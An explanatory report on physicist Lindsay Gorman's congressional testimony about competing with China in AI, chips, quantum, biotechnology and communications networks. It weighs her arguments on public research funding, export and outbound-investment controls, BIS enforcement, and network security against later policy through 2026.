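# Lindsay Gorman's testimony to Congress on China, technology and national security

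## Who Gorman is, where she testified, and her case for public investment

Lindsay Gorman is an American physicist and technology-policy researcher. Since 2023 she has testified several times, to Congress and to a commission that advises it, on how the United States should compete with China in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, telecommunications and other fields that the US government calls critical and emerging technologies because they affect national security. According to the German Marshall Fund's biography, *Lindsay Gorman*, she studied physics at Princeton and Stanford, helped build a self-driving car for a Pentagon competition, and advised Senator Mark Warner on technology. In the Biden White House she worked on strategy for technology competition and started the AI workstream of the Trade and Technology Council, a forum that the United States and the European Union set up in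 2021. She later led a research team at the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank that focuses on US-European relations. She therefore has first-hand experience of both research and policymaking, but she also helped make some of the policy that members of Congress later asked her to assess.

The public record holds at least five appearances:

- June 2023, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Gorman's written testimony to the commission dealt with where American and European technology policy converge.
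- 26 July 2023, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, on leadership in critical and emerging technologies.
- 18 January 2024, the Senate Banking Committee, on outpacing China in those technologies, chiefly through controls on exports and investment.
- 15 February 2024, the communications subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Her statement there was *Securing Communications Networks from Foreign Adversaries*.
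- 22 July 2026, the same subcommittee, on AI, sixth-generation (6G) mobile networks and Chinese AI models. This was a legislative hearing, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee's notice of it (2026) lists six bills.

She has also testified to the Australian Parliament, according to *Lindsay Gorman*, a biography from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, the German Marshall Fund programme that housed her team.

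Unlike the other bodies on the list, the commission is made up of people from outside Congress, appointed by congressional leaders. Congress created it in 2000 to study the security side of economic relations with China. It can recommend laws but cannot introduce or pass them.

A witness at a congressional hearing testifies in three ways. The written statement goes into the record and can be long; the one Gorman gave the Senate runs to 13 pages. The oral statement lasts about five minutes. Each member then has five minutes to question the witnesses, and may send further questions afterwards. The prepared and spoken remarks sometimes differ. Gorman's prepared opening for July 2023, which the German Marshall Fund published as *Ensuring US Leadership in the Critical and Emerging Technologies*, includes a passage on the fall of two North American telecommunications firms and a call for "an iterative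 process to direct modern industrial policy". She left both out of her oral statement, and the call for industrial policy came up only because a member had read her written remarks.

### The hearing of 26 July 2023

The select committee could investigate and make recommendations, but it could not send a bill to the House floor, so its members were not considering any particular legislation that evening. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired the hearing, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois led the Democrats. The transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commanding Heights* (2023), lists three witnesses: Gorman; Josh Wolfe, co-founder of the venture capital firm Lux Capital; and William Evanina, who used to run the National Counterintelligence and Security Center.

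Gorman began her case by telling the committee that leadership in these technologies is now "a dominant mode of national power", because it drives economies, advances militaries and lets the leader write the standards that others adopt. She spent the most time on the values and practices that Chinese standards might spread. Chatbots in China must promote "core socialist values", surveillance systems there try to identify Uyghur Muslims by their features, and Chinese companies were selling technology abroad along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

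She then blamed American policy for the country's position. She said the United States had for decades let China pursue technological dominance almost unopposed, because it naively expected economic integration to liberalise Chinese politics and did not see how Beijing could use interdependence as a weapon. If she is right, the United States has a reason to act, but her account does not establish what it should do.

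In her *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2024), Gorman sorted the possible responses into two kinds. "Promote" tools, such as research grants, subsidies and visas for scientists, build up a country's own technology. "Protect" tools, such as export controls and investment screening, stop a rival from acquiring it. Gorman wanted a blend of both. She made her fullest case for promote tools at the July 2023 hearing, though she also asked there for a new export control regime and for screening of American investment in China.

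Both kinds of tool respond to what US officials call military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its civilian and military research, industry and talent. The Defense Department account that Gorman quoted to the Senate divides the policy into six efforts, including merging the defence and civilian industrial bases, training people across both, and building military requirements into civilian infrastructure. She argues that nobody can be confident a civilian use in China will stay civilian. Evanina went further in July 2023, telling members that he had never seen a Chinese company free of Communist Party ownership, operation or influence, and that every dollar spent on a civilian effort there is also a military dollar. Gorman's argument is easier to defend because it rests on uncertainty about where technology ends up and doesn't require a claim about every company.

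### Public research and the industries that grew from it

Gorman's central argument was that the state helps produce American technology. She called the common belief that private firms produce it without the state, or in spite of it, a misconception. She drew on the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who has traced the technologies inside the iPhone to public research. Gorman said that the touchscreen, the Siri voice software, GPS and the internet came from scientists in public programmes in the United States and Europe.

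Her other example came from her own experience in the Urban Challenge, a national competition to build a car that could drive itself in a city, held in 2007 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Gorman's team fitted an ordinary Ford with radar, other sensors and electronic controls. She said this "government-driven garage project" contributed to modern vehicles, and participants went on to build the commercial self-driving industry.

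These two cases support slightly different policies. DARPA set a goal for the Urban Challenge and let teams compete to reach it, which is a fairly light form of directed research. The funders of GPS and the early internet were not trying to make a phone. The iPhone is therefore good evidence that public research produces valuable technology, but much weaker evidence that officials can predict which research will do so.

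The passage on telecommunications that she did not read aloud is weaker still. In the 1990s, she wrote, the North American firms Lucent and Nortel "cornered the market"; by 2008 Nortel was bankrupt and Lucent had been sold off, while the Chinese firm Huawei grew until its 5G equipment was in more than 50 countries. Gorman attributed Huawei's rise both to Chinese subsidies and technology transfer and to "democratic apathy towards our own strengths". Nortel actually filed for bankruptcy in January 2009, and Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Both had also suffered badly in the telecoms crash of 2001, and Nortel had an accounting scandal. Lucent is a bigger problem for her case because it did not fail for lack of research. It owned Bell Labs, one of the great research laboratories of the twentieth century, where Gorman had her first job. If Lucent's history supports public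 spending, it supports spending on manufacturers and their customers, which is more contentious than paying for science.

She ended her statement with American advantages: an open system of innovation, talent from home and abroad, an "attractive, if imperfect" example, and allies that China lacks. When Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked how to outcompete China in AI, she called for more H-1B visas, which admit skilled workers, and an expansion of Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign graduates work in the country for a time. Wolfe wanted to give a green card to everyone who earned a serious advanced degree, on condition that they stayed a while. H-1B policy has since moved in the opposite direction, with President Trump putting a $100,000 fee on new petitions in September 2025.

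### Who should choose the fields

All three witnesses favoured more public money for science. Their main disagreement was over how much the government should steer it, though nobody asked Gorman and Wolfe to debate this directly.

Wolfe wanted money for what he called undirected research. He said scientists follow their curiosity and their egos, publish, and criticise each other, and then investors like him look for something to sell. Markets will not pay for this research, so taxpayers must, but afterwards "the free market should be left to do its thing". Gorman wanted the government to keep track of where technology is going. When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about the iterative process in her written remarks, she described a continuous review of which technologies will matter in 5, 10 and 15 years, where China leads, where the United States leads and where allies can help. The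 results would feed into public research programmes. She justified repeating the review by pointing out that large language models had changed a great deal in the year since Congress passed its last big technology law.

In some of her answers, Gorman called for public investment in software for designing chips, tools for processing semiconductors, and AI for scientific discovery in medicine and energy. She also wanted money for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers train AI on sensitive records without exposing them. She said that hospitals do not share mammograms with one another, so breast cancer research lacks AI systems it could otherwise have. For biotechnology, she proposed an international project among democracies, modeled on the Human Genome Project. She told Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey that, as a general rule, government should step in where an investment is too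 risky even for venture capitalists.

Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, accepted some funding of basic science but warned that it could grow into "full-blone state-directed, deficit-financed, government-subsidized industrial policy" in imitation of China. He argued that central planning wastes capital and produces no innovators, which is why China steals, and that more public money at home might crowd out private investment. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, answered that basic research creates openings for private investors and does not compete with them. He said that if the cuts continued, "we're not going to have anything left to steal in a decade".

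Auchincloss has the stronger argument on basic research, and Wolfe, whose firm depends on the results, agreed with him. Barr's premise about China has also held up poorly. Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told senators in his *Testimony to the US Senate Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (2026) that the belief that China could not innovate had proved false. But neither point resolves Barr's worry about steering. The witnesses disagreed on priorities. Gorman, a quantum physicist, counted parts of quantum communication among China's strategic leads, while Wolfe said he was "quite skeptical" of quantum technology and thought everyone was neglecting nuclear reactors. Regular review would help officials keep up with the science, but it might not help them drop a field once companies and congressional districts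 depended on the money. Gorman did not address that problem in her answers that evening.

Evanina focused more on the theft of intellectual property, which Gorman treated as one cause among several. Evanina estimated the losses at $300 billion to $600 billion a year and wanted company boards to take responsibility for protecting what they own. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether he would oppose a cut to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, he at first said he could support one if the money went to security. He then agreed that research funding should rise, along with spending to protect the results.

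### The claim that China leads in 37 of 44 technologies

In her statement, Gorman cited the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, saying that China "holds global leads in 37 of the 44 technology areas they track". ASPI measured leads in research by ranking countries, for each technology, on their share of the most-cited 10% of papers published from 2018 to 2022.

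A country can lead in such papers without leading in the technology. Firms and militaries keep much of their best work unpublished, researchers may cite their compatriots more readily than foreigners, and a paper doesn't show whether anyone can make the thing reliably and at a reasonable price. ASPI put China far ahead in research on advanced aircraft engines, for instance, yet China's C919 airliner uses engines from a Franco-American company. Krishnamoorthi showed the committee a count that favored the United States. A Chinese newspaper had listed 35 "chokepoint" technologies that China struggled to develop for itself, and the leading companies in 25 of them were American.

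Gorman warned that "there is no definitive accounting", and her own list of Chinese leads was much shorter than ASPI's, which covered 37 out of 44 technologies. She named 5G implementation, AI surveillance and elements of quantum communication, and described China as a "fast follower" in many other fields. Later in the hearing she said that policymakers were "flying blind" for lack of good data, which was her reason for proposing a national analysis centre. That view is hard to reconcile with relying on ASPI's figure.

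ASPI's later editions show the research gap widening. In 2024 it ranked China first in 57 of 64 technologies, up from 3 of the same 64 two decades earlier, and in late 2025 it ranked China first in 66 of 74. Because the list keeps growing, proportions are a fairer comparison. China led in 84 per cent of the technologies in the edition Gorman used and 89 per cent in each of the next two. These figures are poor evidence of who commands the technologies, but rather good evidence that the United States has lost ground in published science, which is the point her case for research funding depends on.

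### The CHIPS and Science Act, then and now

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 was the law behind most of the evening's argument. It provided about $52 billion outright for semiconductor manufacturing, which a Michigan member of Congress who had helped to pass the act described in the Congressional Record (2023) as "a real investment in industrial policy". For science, it mostly authorised spending, setting targets that later budgets might not meet.

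In July 2023, Khanna told the witnesses that the act set a target of $15 billion for the NSF, that Congress had given it about $9.8 billion the year before, and that the new Republican budget would go lower. Kim pointed out that every Democrat on the committee had voted for the act and every Republican against it. Gorman called it a bipartisan achievement that had made up for some of the decades of underfunding, and said "it can't be a one-time deal".

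Congress has not followed that advice on science. It gave the NSF about $9.1 billion for 2024 and $8.75 billion for 2026, though President Trump had asked for less than half the latter amount. Manufacturing has fared better. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for building chip plants from 25 to 35 per cent, and the next month the Trump administration converted grants to Intel into a stake of roughly 10 per cent in the company. The Intel stake involves the state more directly in a single firm than anything Gorman proposed at the hearing, and there is no visible sign that she influenced it. The closest thing in law to her iterative process is a provision of the 2022 act, passed before her testimony, that requires the NSF to review its list of key technology areas every year.

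Gorman was still arguing for public investment in July 2026. Her example three years earlier had been the iPhone. In the *Testimony of Lindsay Gorman* (2026), she used the internet's basic protocols, which came out of DARPA research in the 1970s, to argue that public money had built an open foundation from which American companies grew rich. She worried that the equivalent foundation for AI was stalling while Chinese developers gave their models away. Her requests had become narrower and easier to legislate. She asked for computing power for academic and non-profit developers of open-source models, money to move 6G research from laboratory to market, and a statute to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers.

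## Controls on exports and investment, and the means to enforce them

Gorman made her case for protect tools before the Senate Banking Committee on 18 January 2024. This committee writes legislation, which the select committee does not, and in 2018 it had updated the statutes behind the two main American tools, export controls and foreign investment review. Export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), forbid companies to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require them to get a licence first. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American companies, and a 2018 law called FIRRMA widened its powers. Gorman calls this use of economic and technology policy for national security aims "techno-economic statecraft".

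The senators were not considering a single bill. In *Statement of Chairman Sherrod Brown*, Brown (2024), the Ohio senator who chaired the hearing, complained that the House had blocked an amendment by Bob Casey and John Cornyn to monitor American investment in Chinese critical technology, after 91 senators had voted for it. Gorman appeared with Emily Kilcrease, a former trade official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Jamil Jaffer, who founded a national security institute at George Mason University. The Calhoun Journal reported that Jaffer wanted more aggressive online and economic measures against China.

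### Why Cold War controls no longer fit

American officials designed many of their controls to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and for that purpose they could usually tell civilian from military use. Uranium, the standard example, becomes weapons-grade above a certain level of enrichment, and reaching that level takes time and leaves signs. Gorman gave the committee three reasons why this model has stopped working.

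Her first point was that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology have no such threshold. A quantum computer that helps chemists could also break the encryption on messages to submarines. Her second concerned China's policy of military-civil fusion. Her third was that some of the harms are not military: human rights abuses, autocratic values built into technical standards, and dependence on Chinese suppliers.

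The first reason needs qualifying, because BIS had already found another kind of threshold. Kilcrease (2024) explained in *U.S. Economic Security Strategy, Authorities, and Bureaucratic Capacity* that the chip controls of October 2022 set a clear threshold based on how advanced a technology is, and apply it to every user in China. Officials then don't have to guess what a buyer intends. But a chip designer can build to just below the threshold. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, promptly did this, and BIS had to revise the threshold a year later. On the third reason, Kilcrease noted that American law already lets BIS use controls to protect human rights. Gorman's complaint therefore applies mainly to the international agreements.

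### What a government can control

Gorman broke each technology down into its inputs. For AI these are data, algorithms and computing power, and the 2022 controls targeted computing power. They combined limits on everyone in China with limits on particular organisations on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. They also restricted the help Americans could give Chinese chipmakers and used the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control a product made abroad, even one with no American parts, if the manufacturer used American machines or design software. According to Kilcrease, virtually every chip in the world meets that condition.

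Gorman thought this a "holistic approach" but saw several gaps. The Netherlands and Japan had adopted similar controls, but Germany, whose firms Zeiss and Trumpf supply the Dutch lithography company ASML, had not. Smugglers were moving chips. Chinese developers who could not buy a chip could rent the same processing power from a cloud provider, which she called a "glaring loophole". She also warned that, with new advances, focusing on hardware might not be enough. A year later, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave that warning some support by releasing competitive models trained on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 rules.

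She was less hopeful about controls on biotechnology, because China's manufacturing is highly developed and the United States depends on it for pharmaceutical ingredients. Her main example was CFIUS's 2012 decision to let the Chinese genomics company BGI buy Complete Genomics of California. BIS later put several BGI affiliates on the Entity List, citing surveillance and the risk that genetic data would reach the military. By then BGI had more than 200 subsidiaries worldwide, most of them not on the list. Gorman called this "a complete failure of imagination". She is probably right, but the case supports better forecasting more than new powers, because CFIUS reviewed the purchase and could have recommended that the president stop it.

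The race in quantum technology is to build a fault-tolerant computer, one that controls its errors well enough to break the encryption that protects intelligence and nuclear systems. BIS had listed Chinese firms such as QuantumCTek, and the Treasury was proposing to bar American investment in Chinese quantum computers and their components, in sensors and networks, and in chips that operate below 4.5 kelvin. Gorman saw a case for securing a significant American lead. She added that researchers had not settled on the best approach, so officials would have to keep tracking the science to know which parts mattered.

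### Catching evasion, and paying for it

Companies on the Entity List regularly set up subsidiaries and shell companies to get around it. Gorman wanted BIS to have link-analysis software that maps ownership and trade ties, draws on Chinese-language business records, and flags a new firm if a listed one owns part of it. Nextgov's *Enhanced analytics can make tech export controls more effective, experts say* (2024) reported that she told senators "we do not have the tools" to understand how a new restriction would affect American businesses or China's own capacity.

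Her evidence that such software would work was thin. She cited a US Army system for forecasting spare parts that cut staff hours by 88 per cent, a figure from the software vendor's own case study. Detecting smuggling is a different task, because smugglers work hard to stay out of the records. Gorman conceded that data on export evasion would be harder to get.

She also suggested putting location tags on controlled hardware so that analysts could track it around the world. She credited the idea to a newspaper article by Chris Miller and Jordan Schneider from the month before, and Kilcrease made a similar proposal at the same hearing. Kilcrease's colleagues at CNAS had estimated that a registry of AI chips, with random inspections, would cost $10 million to $12 million.

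Both women wanted a bigger budget for BIS. It had $191 million in 2023, and the Biden administration requested $222 million for 2024. Gorman pointed out that $16.866 million of the $31 million increase would only cover inflation, which leaves about $14.1 million, or some 7 per cent, of real growth. She asked Congress to grant the full request and add $14 million for priorities it left unfunded, including part of a new data science unit. That would have roughly doubled the real increase and brought the total to about $236 million.

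Brown said the export control budget was roughly the same as a decade earlier. BIS's total budget had grown from $101 million in 2012, or about $133 million after inflation, but Kilcrease found that much of the growth had gone to pay and to other duties, such as regulating imports of information technology. Meanwhile, licence applications had risen from between 24,000 and 31,000 a year in 2014 and 2015 to nearly 40,000 in 2020. Congress held BIS at $191 million for 2024 and 2025 and raised it to about $235 million for 2026. That is almost exactly Gorman's total, but it came two years late and buys less.

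Steve Coonen, who had resigned in protest as the Pentagon's lead adviser on technology exports to China, did not think money was the problem. He sent written testimony to the July 2023 hearing at which Gorman spoke. In *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies*, Coonen (2023) objected that the government approved more than 90 per cent of licence applications for China. American inspectors there had 180 days after shipment to ask to see where a product had gone, compared with five years in other countries. He argued that until Beijing agreed to proper checks, the only responsible course was to deny most exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. He put the licensed trade at $1.1 billion in 2022, or 0.7 per cent of American exports to China.

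The approval rate doesn't prove much by itself, since companies seldom apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse. Coonen accepted that companies hold back but denied that this explained the rate. His point about inspections is harder to answer. Software that traces shell companies doesn't address it, but location tags might, because inspectors don't need to visit a chip that reports its own position.

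Coonen also dismissed the Entity List as "whack-a-mole" and wanted BIS to list whole corporate groups. Gorman's account of BGI supports him on this point. BIS came close to doing this in September 2025, when it extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later the Trump administration suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

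### Bringing allies along

If the United States alone refuses to sell China a technology, foreign competitors may sell it instead, so American firms lose the revenue and China still gets the technology. Kilcrease gave the example of satellites, where European companies kept helping China after Washington imposed controls. Gorman concluded that multilateral action is "a necessity", though she acknowledged that how quickly competitors step in depends on how far American firms dominate the market. Coonen called the preference for multilateral controls a red herring. He argued that allies follow when Washington moves first, and that some technologies have no supplier outside the United States.

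The chip controls suggest that both were partly right. The Dutch and Japanese governments acted only after the Americans had, as Coonen would expect. But the United States needed them to act, because their companies make machines that Chinese chipmakers could have bought instead of American ones. The case best fits Kilcrease's position that acting alone can work for a while and may prompt others to join, but that the effect wears off.

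Gorman cited FIRRMA as a model for bringing allies in. The law set up a formal process for sharing information with them, the Treasury offered technical help to governments that wanted to screen investment, and countries with good enough screening could earn lighter review of their own investments in America. The number of EU members with investment screening rose from 11 in 2017 to 21 by October 2023, a result she called "a resounding success." She wanted the Treasury to offer the same help with screening outbound investment, and the Commerce Department to offer it with export controls.

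Screening spread, but the numbers don't establish that FIRRMA was the cause. The European Commission proposed its own framework in September 2017, eleven months before FIRRMA became law, after Chinese takeovers such as that of the German robot maker Kuka had alarmed several governments. The promise of lighter review also had little effect in Europe. Washington first exempted Australia, Canada and Britain, then New Zealand, all of which are outside the EU. Technical help may well have improved new screening systems, and that more modest benefit would still justify the cost.

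Gorman's most ambitious proposal was a new international export control regime for critical and emerging technologies that would give strong weight to human rights. The existing regime for dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, includes Russia and works by consensus. Kilcrease thought a new regime could complement it but reported that key partners doubted that one was viable. As an alternative, she suggested helping allies impose controls under their own laws, so that the United States could form coalitions case by case.

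Governments have since taken steps in that direction, but none has set up the regime that Gorman described. In September 2024, BIS put new controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent rules.

### Do controls speed up China's chip industry?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the chip controls "a failure" in May 2025 and said they had spurred on Chinese competitors. Huang has an obvious interest, but the same worry had been raised at the hearing by Kilcrease, who has none. After the United States cut off its supply of chips, Huawei invested heavily in making its own, and in late 2023 it sold a phone with an advanced processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Kilcrease also warned that the controls were pushing Chinese money into older kinds of chip, where export controls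 are useless because China already has the technology. In the longer run, she said, foreign chip plants might replace American machines with Dutch or Japanese ones to escape American rules.

However, China's campaign for self-sufficiency began before the controls, with Beijing setting up its national chip investment fund in 2014. It is also not clear that selling to China weakens the campaign. When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of a less powerful chip, the H20, in July 2025, Chinese officials summoned the company over suspected tracking features and discouraged firms from buying it. The episode also suggests that location tags give Beijing a reason to reject the hardware.

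There is also evidence that the controls hurt Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine, but that it had yet to produce a working chip and might not do so until 2028 or 2030. Chinese companies were still seeking large quantities of American chips in late 2026. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) described documents showing that the administration had approved huge sales to them.

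The controls have probably made Beijing more determined and given Huawei a protected market, while leaving Chinese AI developers short of computing power in the meantime. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the next few years of AI matter compared with the decade after. Gorman assumes that a lead now is very valuable, and her testimony did not quantify the controls' drawbacks.

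### American money in Chinese technology

Export controls don't cover some of what an investor can bring. Kilcrease gave the example of a chip plant, whose owners must manage complicated supply chains, keep skilled workers and survive intense competition. An experienced American investor can teach a Chinese company to do these things without exporting anything that needs a licence.

President Biden ordered limits on such investment in August 2023, covering semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. The order applied only to China and left out biotechnology and human rights, as *President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment* (2023) noted. Senator Bob Menendez of New Jersey asked Gorman at the hearing whether the order was broad enough and said he feared "it may be too limited", according to WRNJ Radio's *Menendez participates in Senate Banking Committee hearing*. In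 her written statement, Gorman argued that the rules should go further and, at a minimum, restrict private investment in any company on the Entity List or the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies.

Both witnesses also saw problems with the draft rules for AI. These would have banned investment in systems designed "exclusively" for military, intelligence or surveillance use, which Kilcrease expected to cover almost nothing. The Treasury's final rule, which took effect in January 2025, added systems that are merely intended for such uses. Officials again had no threshold separating civilian from military technology, so they chose a technical one and included any system trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

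Congress was slower to act on outbound investment. The Casey-Cornyn amendment would have required investors to notify the government of certain deals, but it was left out of the final defence bill in December 2023 (Export Compliance Daily, *Senators Plug Bills on China Sanctions, Outbound Investment*, 2024). The House had two competing bills, one that would have regulated whole sectors and another that relied on sanctions against particular companies (Congressional Research Service, *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, 2024). A year later, Cornyn protested that Congress had left the matter out again (*Outbound Investment Transparency*, 2024).

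Congress passed outbound investment screening in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. The act writes the Treasury's existing programme into law, adds hypersonic and high-performance computing technology, and extends the programme to other adversaries, including Russia and Iran. It resembles what Gorman asked for, but Casey and Cornyn had been pressing for outbound screening since 2021, and her written statement did not mention their amendment. Little is public about how well the programme works. In a letter, Warren, Schumer and colleagues asked how many transactions investors had reported since the programme began and what further powers the Treasury needed.

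The same defence act included a version of the BIOSECURE Act, which bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from biotechnology companies of concern. Kilcrease had mentioned such a bill at the hearing. Gorman's statement described the danger from BGI but did not propose limiting procurement. The outbound investment law still does not cover biotechnology, and Nikakhtar (2026), a former Commerce official, told a Senate committee in July 2026 that American capital and licensing deals were fuelling the Chinese industry.

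### Chips since the hearing

Gorman had quoted with approval the Biden administration's aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in chips. President Trump moved away from that aim on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. The same day, the Justice Department announced a case against a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Nash reported that by November 2026, federal investigators were looking into whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms.

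BIS addressed the cloud loophole with a rule nearly three years after Gorman described it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost remote access to such chips entirely.

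The main proposal in Congress is the AI Overwatch Act, from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. According to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, congressional negotiators added it to the 2027 defence bill in July 2026, and Nvidia and its rival AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften it. Outside Congress, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for keeping such provisions out of the defence bill to avoid harming the chip industry.

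Tim Scott, who had been the senior Republican at Gorman's hearing and now chairs the committee, was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that he agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach three chip bills. Huang testified to the committee the same day. Four days later, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quoted Banks urging the Senate to pass the package, and named Tom Cotton of Arkansas among the other senators with measures in it. Cotton also sponsors the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require makers of advanced chips to build in a way to verify the chips' location. Even if the Blackwell ban becomes law, BIS could go on approving H200 sales case by case.

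## Communications networks, personal data and Chinese-owned apps

Four weeks after the Senate hearing, on 15 February 2024, Gorman testified to the House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee on Communications and Technology, which writes the laws for American telephone and internet networks. She appeared with James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, two other Washington research groups. This time members had proposals in front of them, and Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Congressional Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Securing U.S. Communications Networks* (2024) lists five:

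- The Countering CCP Drones Act would put the Chinese drone maker DJI on the "covered list" of equipment that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a security risk and will not approve for sale.
- The Foreign Adversary Communications Transparency Act would make the FCC publish a yearly list of licence holders with owners in China, Russia and four other countries.
- The FUTURE Networks Act would set up an FCC task force on 6G.
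- One draft bill would have the Commerce Department study the risk from routers, modems and drones made by companies with ties to adversaries.
- Another draft would have it study how to make Taiwan's communications networks more resilient.

Gorman did not endorse any of these by name in her written statement, though a 6G task force fits what she asked for. Lewis supported the router study and the listing of DJI. Bob Latta of Ohio, the subcommittee chairman, introduced all but the Taiwan draft for a vote in March in *Subcommittee Chair Latta Opening Remarks at Communications and Technology Subcommittee Markup* (2024).

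### The internet as a stack of layers

Gorman's testimony focused on what she calls the Future Internet, the technologies and standards that will shape digital connectivity over the next 30 years. She divided it into three layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure, such as mobile networks, undersea cables and internet protocols. The second is the applications that use this infrastructure and its data, often with AI. The third is the governance rules that come with the technology. She argued that a country strong in one layer gains an advantage in the others, particularly if it builds the infrastructure.

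The history of mobile networks only partly supports the idea that controlling network infrastructure helps win the markets for services that run on it. Huawei does sell cloud services and surveillance systems to governments that bought its network equipment. But the United States has had no major manufacturer of that equipment since Lucent's merger, and American companies still came to dominate smartphone software and cloud computing. TikTok gained about 170 million American users without relying on Chinese infrastructure. Controlling the infrastructure probably matters more for monitoring or interrupting traffic than for winning markets.

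### Dependence and espionage

One of the two dangers Gorman described was dependence. If companies answerable to Beijing control American or allied networks, she argued, China could hold those networks hostage in a crisis. Her example was Vietnam, which rejected China's claims in the South China Sea. Since 2014, she said, Chinese investors have frozen energy projects there, and hackers linked to China have attacked Vietnamese airports and officials.

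The frozen projects in the example were economic pressure and the airport attacks were hacking, so neither involved a supplier turning off its own equipment. Lewis, who shared most of Gorman's concerns, told the subcommittee that "we have seen rampant espionage, but so far no disruption".

The case for acting therefore rests on what China could do. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies and citizens to help the intelligence services, and Lewis pointed out that Beijing can invoke it even against a company with a clean record. Suppliers can also disable equipment remotely. In November 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Deye shut down some of its solar inverters in the United States, apparently because of a commercial dispute over who could sell them. The risk justifies keeping Chinese suppliers out of the most sensitive networks, but it is hard to say how likely Beijing is to use this power outside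 a war.

The other danger is espionage and sabotage, for which the evidence is much stronger. A week before the hearing, American and allied security agencies published an advisory on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. The group had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, and the agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt them in a conflict. Gorman said these motives should make any American "deeply skeptical" of providers based in the People's Republic of China.

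Volt Typhoon broke into networks by hacking and didn't need a Chinese supplier. It hid its traffic behind hundreds of home and small-office routers, most of them old models from two American companies, Cisco and Netgear, that no longer received security updates. Singleton (2024) described Chinese hackers exploiting flaws in products from Microsoft, F5 and Pulse Secure, which are also American. The intrusions are evidence of Beijing's intentions, and a government that spends years breaking into networks would presumably welcome the easier access a supplier could give it. But a company could remove all its Chinese equipment and remain just as exposed to Volt Typhoon.

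Later that year investigators found that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into AT&T, Verizon and other carriers. In *Luján Chairs Broadband Subcommittee Hearing on Communications Networks Safety and Security*, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico said the attack showed that even the largest American corporations were vulnerable. The FCC ruled in January 2025 that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks, but reversed the ruling that November under new leadership. Meanwhile it extended its bans on foreign equipment, adding new foreign-made drones to the covered list in December 2025, a step well beyond the DJI bill, and new foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026. Regulators have done more to restrict suppliers than to prevent hacking, which has caused nearly all the known damage.

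Gorman also wanted the government to warn infrastructure companies about state hackers, and to require companies to report intrusions so that officials could see the whole pattern. Congress had already ordered such reporting in 2022, but the federal cybersecurity agency missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule.

### The $300 billion estimate

Gorman told the subcommittee that the United States loses around $300 billion a year to Chinese theft of intellectual property. The text of her statement gives no source. The number matches a 2013 estimate by a private group, the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, but that estimate covered theft by every country. The commission attributed 50 to 80 per cent of the problem to China, which would put China's share at $150 billion to $240 billion.

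Even the total was a rough estimate, since the commission described the losses as comparable to American exports to Asia and did not add up known cases. Its 2017 update gave a range of $225 billion to $600 billion, which included counterfeit goods and pirated software as well as trade secrets. Chinese theft is certainly large, but nobody has measured it well enough to support a single figure. Much of what these estimates count also has little to do with the security of communications networks.

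### Replacing Huawei and preparing for 6G

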